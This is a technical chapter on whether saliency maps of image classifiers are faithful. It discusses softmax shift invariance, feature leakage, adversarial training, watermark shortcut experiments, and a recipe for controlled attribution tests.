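If the lines stay in the same place in both checks, they are not evidence of why the network preferred this class. If they move, they may still be noise, as with the plain gradient in an untrained network, so it helps to check whether they move to the right object. A network that predicts a single number, such as a child's age, has no other class to switch to, so only the randomization check can be used.

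## Image structure in the gradients of trained networks

The plain gradient passed the weight randomization test, so it depends on what the network has learned. But a class score can contain a part that is the same for every class, and the gradient of that part appears in the heatmap even though it doesn't affect which class the network predicts. A trained network can also be sensitive to places where a decisive feature might have been, and its gradient then highlights parts of the image that did not contribute to its prediction.

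### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from a familiar property of the softmax, which gives class $i$ the probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{S_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}$$

Adding any function $g(x)$ of the image to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so the probabilities, the predicted class and the training loss stay the same. But the plain gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla S_i$ to $\nabla S_i+\nabla g$, so it can take any form.

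Suppose $g$ measures the strength of the edges in the image, by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$g(x)=\frac k2\sum_{\text{neighbours }p,q}(x_p-x_q)^2$$

Away from the border, the derivative at a pixel is $k$ times the difference between four times the pixel's value and the sum of its four neighbours' values. This is $-k$ times the output of the Laplace filter, so this $g$ adds an edge map to every heatmap.

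An invented network classifies a row of six pixels as bird or aeroplane from the sixth pixel alone, with $S_\text{bird}=2x_6$ and $S_\text{plane}=1$. If the row steps from a dark bird at 0.1 to a bright sky at 0.9, the logits are 1.8 and 1, and the probability of "bird" is 0.69. With $k=5$, the step gives $g=2.5\times0.8^2=1.6$. Adding $g$ to both logits raises them to 3.4 and 2.6, so the probability stays at 0.69.

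| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gradient of bird logit, without $g$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient of bird logit, with $g$ | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient of aeroplane logit, with $g$ | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of the logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient of log-probability of "bird" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |

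With $g$ included, the bird's outline is twice as strong in the heatmap as the only pixel that affects the decision. Both maps describe their logits correctly, since a sharper outline would raise both logits, but a map of one logit does not explain the decision between the two.

Weight randomization would not reveal the problem. Because $g$ depends on the network's weights, randomizing them changes the edge part of the map along with the rest, and the method passes the test. The outline might also be missing from an untrained network's map, so contours that appear only after training can still be irrelevant to the decision.

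The argument shows what is possible, but Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments don't measure how large the common part is in ordinary networks. The softmax loss doesn't limit its size. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, should reduce useless computation, but features that are useful for some classes could still raise all the logits together.

### Removing the common part

The gradient of a logit difference is free of $g$, because $\nabla g$ appears in both terms and cancels. The same happens with the log-probability, whose gradient is

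$$\nabla\log p_i=\nabla S_i-\sum_j p_j\nabla S_j$$

Adding $g$ to the logits adds $\nabla g$ to the first term. It also adds $\nabla g$ to the weighted average after the minus sign, because the probabilities sum to one.

Attribution methods usually skip the softmax to keep the other classes' scores out of the map. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that the decision depends on the differences between scores, and that the scores themselves need not carry any information about it. They therefore also consider the gradient of the difference between the winning class's score and that of the class with the nearest decision boundary.

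A difference map compares only two classes, such as "bird" and "aeroplane". The log-probability covers all classes, but its gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident. With two classes, this gradient equals the difference map multiplied by the probability of the other class, which is 0.31 in the example. At a confidence of 99.9 per cent the factor would be 0.001, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can dominate gradients this small. Subtracting the average gradient of all the logits also removes $g$ and avoids this problem. The average is worth displaying too. If the bird's outline is strong in the average and weak in the remainder, the outline did little to favour one class over another.

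The subtraction works equally well for gradient times input and integrated gradients, which are linear in the score. It doesn't work for guided backpropagation, because discarding negative values is nonlinear.

Subtraction removes only what all the logits share, so edges that raise one logit more than another remain in the map. Nearly identical probabilities also don't guarantee similar gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency sine term, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by 10.

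Occlusion tests have the same weakness if they measure the fall in a logit. In the example, painting over the bird with sky sets the whole row to 0.9 and removes $g$. Both logits fall by 1.6, which suggests that the bird mattered, but the probability stays at 0.69. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

### Why gradients have structure at all

If the softmax allows any gradient, it is puzzling that the gradients of ordinary networks tend to be strongest on the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of what images look like. The logits define a joint probability density of images and labels,

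$$p(x,y=i)=\frac{e^{S_i(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total equal one. Applying Bayes' rule to this density gives back the softmax. If all classes are equally common, the plain gradient is

$$\nabla S_i(x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y=i)$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes the image more typical of class $i$ according to the implicit model. If that model resembled the real distribution of bird photographs, the gradient would have the structure of a bird photograph, including structure that doesn't help tell birds from aeroplanes.

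To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. One version used score matching, which brings the gradients of the implicit density closer to those of the real density. Another used a penalty with the opposite effect, and a third penalized the size of the gradient. They then generated images from each network by following its gradient from random inputs, and used a separately trained classifier to label the images.

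| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Generated images classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |

Heatmap quality mostly followed the last column. The score-matched and gradient-penalty networks had the cleanest maps, and their accuracy fell least when Srinivas and Fleuret took the pixels that had the smallest gradients and set them to the image's mean value. The anti-score-matched network did worst on both measures.

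These results fit the hypothesis but don't rule out other explanations. The gradient penalty isn't designed to produce a good density model, so a smoother network could explain the improvement just as well. (In a wider search of settings, though, one score-matched network reached 85.64 per cent, above the gradient penalty's result.) The standard network also assigned a higher density to noisy images than to real ones, which is some evidence against the idea that its gradients have structure because it models photographs well. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would produce a good density model.

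They also used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to delete from the standard network's input. The maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalty networks identified dispensable pixels better than the standard network's own gradient did. They count this in favour of those maps, but it also shows that a map can do well on a deletion test for one network without using any information from that network, perhaps because it marks background that most networks don't need.

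### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image was irrelevant to the label. Each image has two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The null block contains a square figure made of straight and slanted lines, whatever the label. Each block is equally likely to be on top.

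A ResNet-18 and a fully connected network both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy. Setting the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions, but their plain gradients highlighted both blocks.

The marks in the null block resemble digits, not the lines of the square figure, so they don't come from the edges of the image. Comparing the heatmap with an edge map would not explain them. The gradient for one image also highlights places where the decisive feature appears in other images, which Shah and colleagues call feature leakage.

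A test of this idea used BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the upper block. Gradients from both kinds of network now highlighted the digit and mostly did not highlight the null block. Networks trained on this version reached only about 55 per cent accuracy when the digit was at the bottom, so they had learned to use the upper block. The original result also held for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits at once.

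Leakage also occurs in methods other than the plain gradient. In BlockMNIST, integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and an occlusion method all highlighted the null block, and LRP sometimes highlighted nothing else. The structure does not seem to be left over from the random weights, though these can produce edges too. On four standard image benchmarks, gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, and those after training were at least ten times as large.

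### A sum that causes leakage

The theory uses a simplified dataset whose simplest version represents each image as a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which is the label, and all the others are zero. Shah and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. If training converges, it converges to a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. They prove that one such classifier has a loss gradient of equal size in the first five positions and zero in the last five.

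The classifier in their proof uses only the sum of the first five numbers. For the image (0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), its gradient has the form (c, c, c, c, c | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The first five entries are equal because raising any of those numbers increases the sum by the same amount, even though only the third is nonzero in the image. In an experiment, trained networks with 10,000 hidden units classified every example correctly and had the same kind of gradient.

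The softmax shift can't explain the leakage, because $g$ has no effect on the gradient of the loss. The gradient correctly shows which changes would affect the output, but it doesn't show which parts of this image led to the prediction. Shah and colleagues accept that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but warn that a viewer could take marks on the null block as evidence that the square figure mattered. Similarly, a network trained on images with birds in all parts of the frame might have large gradients in an empty patch of sky, because a beak there would be evidence for a bird.

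### The same question with photographs

Natural photographs have no block that is known to be irrelevant, so Shah and colleagues used retraining. For each image, they kept the $k$ per cent of pixels with the largest gradients, blacked out the rest and trained a new network on the masked images. They then trained a second network the same way, keeping the pixels with the smallest gradients. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the accuracy of the first network minus that of the second. Ranking pixels at random gives an expected value of zero.

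For standard ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative when $k$ was below 40 per cent, so the pixels with small gradients were more useful for classification than those with large ones. The gradients of a fully connected network did no better than random rankings on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, but did better than random on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For the ResNets, the gradient of the loss also gave negative values at small $k$, so a function common to all the logits doesn't explain the result.

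DiffROAR shows which pixels a new network can use to predict the label, but the original network may have used others. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes both networks learn the same features. The pattern of blacked-out pixels can also reveal the label. If the remaining pixels trace the outline of a bird, a new network could recognise the outline without using the pixels' colours.

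### What adversarial training changes

Very small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a standard network misclassify it. Adversarial training prepares the network for them by training on the worst change within a fixed limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\delta$ for the change and $L$ for the loss. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit on BlockMNIST, and their DiffROAR values on the benchmarks were positive. With 20 per cent of pixels kept, three other architectures had DiffROAR values of roughly −5, 2 and 1 points after standard training, and about 15 after adversarial training.

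The list of ten numbers suggests why. If an attacker can change every number by 0.35, lowering the first five changes their sum from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, and the classifier that uses the sum gives the wrong answer. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training, for limits close to 0.5, leads to a classifier that adds up

$$\text{ReLU}(3x_i-1)-\text{ReLU}(-3x_i-1)$$

over the first five positions (up to a constant factor). A number smaller than ⅓ in size contributes nothing and has a gradient of zero, so for the image above only the third position appears in the map. The same attack reduces that position's contribution from 2 to 0.95, and the other four contribute −0.05 each. The total is 0.75, still positive. Shah and colleagues did not prove that training leads to this classifier, but networks trained with a limit of 0.35 did highlight the correct position.

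In this example, adversarial training makes the map more specific by changing the network. The gradient becomes zero at empty positions because small changes there no longer affect the output. The cleaner map is faithful to the new network but doesn't explain the original one.

### More faithful or only more plausible

With photographs, adversarially trained networks tend to have gradients in which the object is easy to recognise. Etmann and colleagues measured this by the alignment between the gradient and the image:

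$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla S(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|}$$

For a linear classifier without a bias term, alignment equals the distance from the image to the decision boundary. For the two-pixel image $x=(3,4)$, a classifier with weights (1, 0) has an alignment of 3, and one with weights (3, 4) has an alignment of 25/5 = 5. The second classifier is more robust on this image, and its gradient equals the image. On ImageNet, Etmann and colleagues found that median alignment rose with median robustness in ResNet-50 networks trained with a gradient penalty.

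A robust network's map may therefore be both faithful and similar to the photograph. But alignment with the photograph is a poor measure of explanation quality, since a copy of the photograph gets the highest possible score. Etmann and colleagues caution against equating the two and note that alignment depends on how the pixels are encoded. Still, *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) describes its heatmaps as more interpretable because they align with the original images.

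Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a better reason to trust these gradients. They divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. They prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier, one that outputs the true probability of each class, contains only signal, and they argue that robust networks come close to this. But the signal isn't necessarily the object. If most birds in a dataset appear against the sky, the sky is part of the signal, and the theory predicts a gradient that isn't confined to the bird. Srinivas et al. also describe a regime of excessive robustness, so more adversarial training isn't always better.

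The maps look clean partly because they are sparse, with large values at only a few pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this sparsity in networks with one hidden layer. An attacker who can change each pixel by $\varepsilon$ can change a linear score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Robust training therefore favours gradients whose absolute values have a small sum, and penalising such a sum is known to favour solutions with many zeros. The paper's theorem covers a closely related training objective, in the limit of unlimited data and width and a vanishing $\varepsilon$. It explains why few pixels stand out, but doesn't imply that those pixels lie on the object.

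Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured both faithfulness and plausibility. Their faithfulness score, ROAD, is higher when accuracy drops quickly as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. They also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate plain gradient maps of Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 1 to 5.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
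|---|---|---|
| ROAD, plain gradient, Fashion MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| ROAD, plain gradient, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| ROAD, plain gradient, ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| "Sufficient to understand the decision" | 2.08 | 2.99 |
| "I trust the model's classification" | 2.02 | 3.08 |

The plain gradient's faithfulness barely changed, while both ratings rose by about a point. Integrated gradients improved more, but not on Fashion MNIST. Their score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. Comparing ROAD scores between networks is somewhat risky, because a network that is robust to missing pixels will score lower even if its map is equally good.

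Adversarial training thus makes the plain gradient more faithful in BlockMNIST, where the irrelevant block is known. For photographs, the evidence of greater faithfulness is mixed, and the gain in plausibility is much clearer. The students' trust was also partly misplaced, because the maps raised their confidence in classifications that were wrong about twice as often. Adversarial training had lowered the networks' accuracy on ordinary test images from 89.9 to 79.9 per cent on Fashion MNIST and from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent on CIFAR-10.

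## Testing with images whose content is controlled

The input-structure confound arises because the most visible thing in a photograph is often the thing the label names. In images built to separate the two, such as those in BlockMNIST, we know which part a successful network has to use, so we can check whether a map marks that part or just whatever stands out.

### Randomization tests on images with two objects

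Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that ordinary images distort the weight randomization test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a trained network has nothing else to use, and its map will correctly show the digit. A random network that preserves its input reasonably well may also give a map of the digit. The two maps then match even if the attribution method is sound. ImageNet photographs may have the same effect, since they often show a single centred object.

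They put this in causal terms. The task $T$, meaning the images and their labels, determines both the trained network $M$ and the test image $X$, and the map $S$ depends on both. The network and the map are therefore also connected by the path $M\leftarrow T\rightarrow X\rightarrow S$, which the original test does not control for. Their remedy is to average the comparison over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \Pr(T=t\mid X=x)\,\big[S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big]$$

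Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is an untrained network. The test by Adebayo and colleagues is the special case in which all the tasks are natural.

Yona and Greenfeld built three artificial tasks:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. For a whole digit, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from the untrained network's.
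- **A digit and a shape.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99 per cent accuracy. On the same picture, the maps highlighted the digit for one network and the shape for the other.
- **Two photographs.** They paired a small photograph from one group of classes, such as espresso or banana, with one from another group, such as baboon or payphone. The label was always the class from the espresso group. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached about 77 per cent accuracy, and its maps marked only the espresso. Before fine-tuning, the same network's maps marked both photographs, as did those of a random network.

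The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed the randomization test on the tasks with two objects. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

They are right that matching maps prove little when an image has only one object, but their criterion is lenient. If a method's map didn't depend on the network for nine tasks but did for the tenth, $\Lambda$ would still differ from zero. They acknowledge that the condition may be too weak to separate methods. A doctor reading a bone X-ray needs a map that depends on the network for that task, and success on images of espresso and baboons doesn't show that a method provides one. The evidence also consists only of example maps, without a similarity score.

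The results fit the account of guided backpropagation as partial reconstruction, in which training can remove irrelevant content from the map. Training doesn't always remove it, since guided backpropagation highlighted the irrelevant block in BlockMNIST, a very similar task. The results also don't contradict the earlier finding that guided backpropagation can't explain the choice between classes, because they only compare networks with different training. None of the comparisons changed the target class within one network or randomized only the top layers, which are the checks that guided backpropagation fails.

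### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark and colleagues tested whether a saliency map can distinguish a mark that matters to the label from one that doesn't. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and overlaid a light, translucent watermark near the top of some. In one version of the dataset, the watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, which made it informative. In another, it appeared on half of each and was uninformative. A third version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained convolutional networks on five random splits of the data, with five sets of initial weights per split.

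The table shows how well the networks told dogs from cats, measured by AUROC. This is the probability, in per cent, that a network gives a randomly chosen dog image a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat image. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50.

| Watermarks in training | Tested on 80/20 | Tested on 50/50 | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative (80/20) | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
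| Uninformative (50/50) | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the top row had learned to use the watermark, since their score fell by 13 points when the watermark was no longer correlated with the label. A useful heatmap should show that they relied on it.

Clark and colleagues then computed heatmaps for every test photograph with and without the watermark, using DeconvNet, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. Gradient SHAP resembles integrated gradients but takes the gradient at random points between the image and the reference. LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions separately. For comparison, they included the output of a Laplace filter and the photograph itself, neither of which uses a network.

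They took absolute values and measured the relative importance of the watermarked area (RIW):

$$\text{RIW}=\frac{\text{average importance of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average importance of all pixels}}$$

The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12 per cent, so an RIW of 2 means that it receives about 24 per cent of the total importance. The averages for watermarked images, with cats and dogs combined, were:

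| | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | None in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Laplace filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Photograph | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2 in every case. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

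When all three kinds of training were pooled, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45 per cent (DeconvNet) and 67 per cent (LRP-ε) of the variance in RIW. The difference between informative and uninformative training explained 2 to 3 per cent. Clark and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps depend far more on what stands out in the image than on what the network has learned.

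### How much the training mattered

The figure of 2 to 3 per cent understates the effect of training, partly because half the images in the pool had no watermark, and those images scored about 1 regardless of training. With LRP-αβ, for example, the informative and uninformative networks averaged 2.0 and 1.7 on watermarked images, but both averaged 1.0 on the others. The large gap in scores between images with and without a watermark also adds to the total variance, which lowers the share that training can explain.

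The published means and standard errors allow a rough recalculation for watermarked images alone. Training then explains about 19 per cent of the variance for LRP-αβ and 9 to 15 per cent for the other methods. (For LRP-αβ, the same calculation on the pooled images gives 67 per cent for the watermark and 3 per cent for training, as published.)

The larger figure wouldn't help a viewer much, because the two averages for LRP-αβ are about one standard deviation apart. Someone who knew both averages and measured the RIW of a single map would still misjudge, about three times in ten, whether the watermark had been informative. Someone judging by eye would probably do worse.

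### When marking the watermark is faithful

Clark and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, had called for formal definitions of a correct explanation. A definition based on the label is useful to someone looking for shortcuts, who wants to find the features associated with it. But the definition depends on the data, not on what the network computes, so a map that highlights a feature not associated with the label can still be faithful to the network.

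By this definition, no map should mark a watermark for the networks trained without watermarks, because for them it has no association with the label. Yet watermarks changed these networks' output. Their AUROC fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half the images of each class had a watermark, and to 84.7 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. Both test sets have watermarks on half their images, so the watermarks hide about as much of the animals in each. The extra drop suggests that the watermark tended to push the answer towards "cat", though it may not have done so in every network, since the scores in that last test had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. A faithful map should mark something that changes the output, and these networks did give watermarks the highest RIW.

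The networks trained on uninformative watermarks had AUROCs between 88.6 and 89.2 on all three test sets, so they had learned to keep the watermark from worsening their predictions overall. Four of the five methods still gave the watermark about 1.7 times the average importance. A stable AUROC doesn't prove that the watermark left each image's score unchanged, since it could have raised some scores and lowered others. Measuring how each image's score changes when the watermark is added would settle this, but the paper doesn't report that measurement.

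### Suppressor variables and absolute values

A network may need the watermark's pixels in order to ignore the watermark. The pixels then act as a suppressor variable, which carries no information about the label but helps the model remove a disturbance from another variable that does.

Suppose that pixel A shows part of a dog with brightness 0.3, and pixel B shows a black background. A watermark adds 0.4 to both. An invented network computes $S=x_A-x_B$, which cancels the watermark and leaves the dog. Gradient times input gives:

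| | $x_A$ | $x_B$ | Score of A | Score of B | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without watermark | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| With watermark | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Pixel B is a suppressor. The map correctly gives it a score, because setting B alone to zero would raise the output by 0.4. But the watermark as a whole has no effect on the output. It adds 0.4 to one pixel's signed score and subtracts 0.4 from the other's, so its contributions cancel. Taking absolute values removes this cancellation and makes the watermark look very important.

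Clark and colleagues took absolute values because they wanted a measure of importance not tied to one class. People often display heatmaps this way, so the results apply to what many users see. But taking absolute values also removes the signs of the scores, which could have distinguished the networks. For methods whose scores add up to the output, the signed sum over the watermark should favour "dog" if the network uses the watermark as a sign of a dog, and should barely change when the watermark is added if the network cancels it.

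They considered suppression and predicted that, if it were the main cause, networks trained on uninformative watermarks would give them much more importance than networks trained without any. They found the opposite and rejected the explanation. But their prediction depends on watermarks having little effect on a network trained without them, and the AUROC scores show otherwise.

As Clark and colleagues point out, a network that merely cancels a watermark doesn't need correcting, and forcing it to ignore those pixels could make it less accurate. A heatmap alone doesn't show whether a network is cancelling the watermark or using it as a shortcut.

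### The same photographs with inverted numbers

Clark and colleagues found stronger evidence against some of the methods when they repeated the study with inverted encoding, so that 1 stood for the darkest pixels and 0 for the brightest. The photographs look the same to a person once decoded, and the absolute output of a Laplace filter doesn't change. The networks also behaved almost exactly as before. Those trained on informative watermarks scored 92.2 when the watermark went with the label and 78.2 when it didn't, so they relied on the watermark about as much as before.

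The heatmaps split into two groups. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of its area, whatever the training. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks that had seen watermarks in training, and showed no clear shift for those that hadn't. These methods followed the size of the pixel values, as one would expect from methods that multiply by the image. DeconvNet and LRP-αβ still gave watermarks more importance, as a Laplace filter does. (The paper is inconsistent about whether LRP-αβ did so after uninformative training.)

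Inverting the encoding turns the black reference used by integrated gradients into a white one. A pale watermark is close to white, so it receives little attribution, and the map is mathematically defensible. But a user looking for the shortcut would find it with one encoding and miss it with the other, even though both networks rely on it. Faithfulness to the output can excuse marking an unfamiliar watermark, but not missing one that the network relies on.

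### Lighter and darker photographs

A second study changed the brightness of whole photographs. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and encoded each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. To make lightness informative about the class, they darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. To make it uninformative, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. The remaining images in both versions, and all images in a baseline version, had a standard distribution of lightness.

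The networks trained on images whose lightness predicted the class relied heavily on lightness. Their AUROC fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when lightness no longer predicted the class, while the other networks stayed between 87 and 90 on every test set.

This test measured the importance of the lightness channel relative to the average of the three channels. With every method except DeconvNet, lightened photographs scored higher than standard ones and darkened photographs scored lower, regardless of training. Multiplication by the image could produce this pattern on its own. The average lightness was 0.5 in standard images, 0.67 in lightened ones and 0.33 in darkened ones. If the gradient stayed the same, multiplying by these values would make the lightness channel's importance about a third higher in lightened images and about a third lower in darkened ones.

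DeconvNet, which doesn't multiply by the image, came closer to what a user would want. Lightness changes made no noticeable difference to its maps after uninformative or baseline training, but after informative training, both darkened and lightened photographs scored slightly higher than standard ones. For the other methods, informative training widened the gap between light and dark images, most of all for LRP-αβ. Training therefore affected these maps too, but a user would need maps from several networks to see the effect.

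### How far the result extends

The image could be expected to strongly influence all five methods tested. Four use the pixel values to calculate their scores, and the fifth, DeconvNet, tends to reconstruct its input. The study leaves out the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, the two methods that passed the weight randomization test, so it can't show that heatmaps in general follow whatever stands out in the image.

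Clark and colleagues ran all the methods with the default settings of standard software packages and used a reference image of zeros for Gradient SHAP. They defend these choices because tuning a method usually requires knowing which pixels it should mark, and someone searching for an unknown shortcut doesn't know that. This defence is persuasive for settings that one would tune to match annotations, but weaker for the reference image, since one can try black, grey and white references without knowing which pixels should be marked.

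Clark and colleagues also used only one type of network, with three convolutional layers and an AUROC of about 90. A deeper network trained on more photographs might learn to discard an uninformative watermark in its early layers, and its maps could leave the watermark out, as in the tasks with two objects. No reply to the paper seems to have been published yet. Clark and colleagues say at one point that their observations rule out an effect of information about the label or of novelty, but later say that neither can be dismissed completely. The later statement fits their data better.

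### The horse and the copyright tag

The best-known case of a heatmap exposing a shortcut also involves a watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image with fixed formulas and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep network first trained on ImageNet. The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 80.5 and 81.6 per cent respectively.

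LRP maps showed a difference that these scores did not. For one photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier's map concentrated on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for years.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted a tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it detected a horse. These experiments would show that the classifier relied on the tag even if the heatmap had been useless. Clark and colleagues suggest that the map may have marked the tag because it stood out, and that the link with horses was a lucky coincidence. The map helped the researchers decide where to look, but an edge map would also have marked the tag, along with every other sharp detail.

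LRP does not always mark what stands out. The deep network's map of the same photograph highlighted the horse and rider but not the tag, and removing the tag left the network's prediction virtually unchanged. Lapuschkin and colleagues made this map using LRP-αβ with the same settings that later marked every kind of watermark in the cat and dog study. The watermarks in that study were much more prominent, and its small network was not pretrained on ImageNet, so either difference could explain why LRP marked the watermarks but not the tag. The two maps of the horse are not perfectly comparable either, because the Fisher vector classifier required different LRP rules.

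The same paper reports a shortcut that an edge detector could hardly have found. Inspecting the deep network's heatmaps one by one had not revealed it, but when Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped them by similarity, they noticed an unusual group among the aeroplanes. The network was using the strips that padded each photograph to a square. For aeroplanes these strips were mostly plain blue, and a Laplace filter gives almost no response on a plain strip. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

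*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) suggests that, in the extreme case, an explanation of a single test image can expose the copyright-tag shortcut. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a VGG-16 network trained on the same collection, whose LRP map also marked the tag, and treats this as confirmation of the shortcut. The cat and dog study makes that inference unsafe, since a tag that was irrelevant to the network's prediction could look much the same in a single map. Cutting the tag out and pasting it into another picture is an easy way to test whether the network relies on it.

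### A recipe for a controlled test

Someone who needs to know whether an attribution method works for a certain type of network and image can run a small version of these studies.

1. **Separate visibility from relevance.** Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, with every combination equally common. Each image had an object label and a scene label, so two networks could train on identical pixels and need different parts of them. It also helps to include a faint mark that determines the label and a bold one that doesn't. Clark and colleagues warn that benchmarks in which the relevant feature stands out can flatter a method.

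2. **Make sure that the network needs the intended feature.** A watermark that always appears on dogs is not enough, because the network can still recognise the dogs. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, first reassigned the labels at random and then added a mark according to the new label. If each of two labels stays the same with probability $r$, a network that ignores the mark can expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. With $r=0.5$ and 200 test images, such a network would reach 60 per cent by luck only about 3 times in 1,000.

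3. **Train under several conditions.** The mark should be informative for some networks, uninformative for others and absent for the rest. Use several sets of initial weights for each condition, and keep an untrained network for comparison.

4. **Measure what each network uses before looking at any map.** When Yang and Kim removed the objects, the accuracy of their object classifier fell from 91.1 to 9.7 per cent, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The scene classifier's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0 to 95.5. For two classes, also record how much the difference between their scores changes when the mark is added to each image. That is the effect a faithful map should reflect.

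5. **Compute the maps in more than one way.** Keep the signed map and the absolute-value map, and repeat the calculation with another reference image or with inverted encoding. Treat the Laplace output and the photograph itself as maps too, as Clark and colleagues did and as Clark had already done with edge filters in *XAI-TRIS* (2024).

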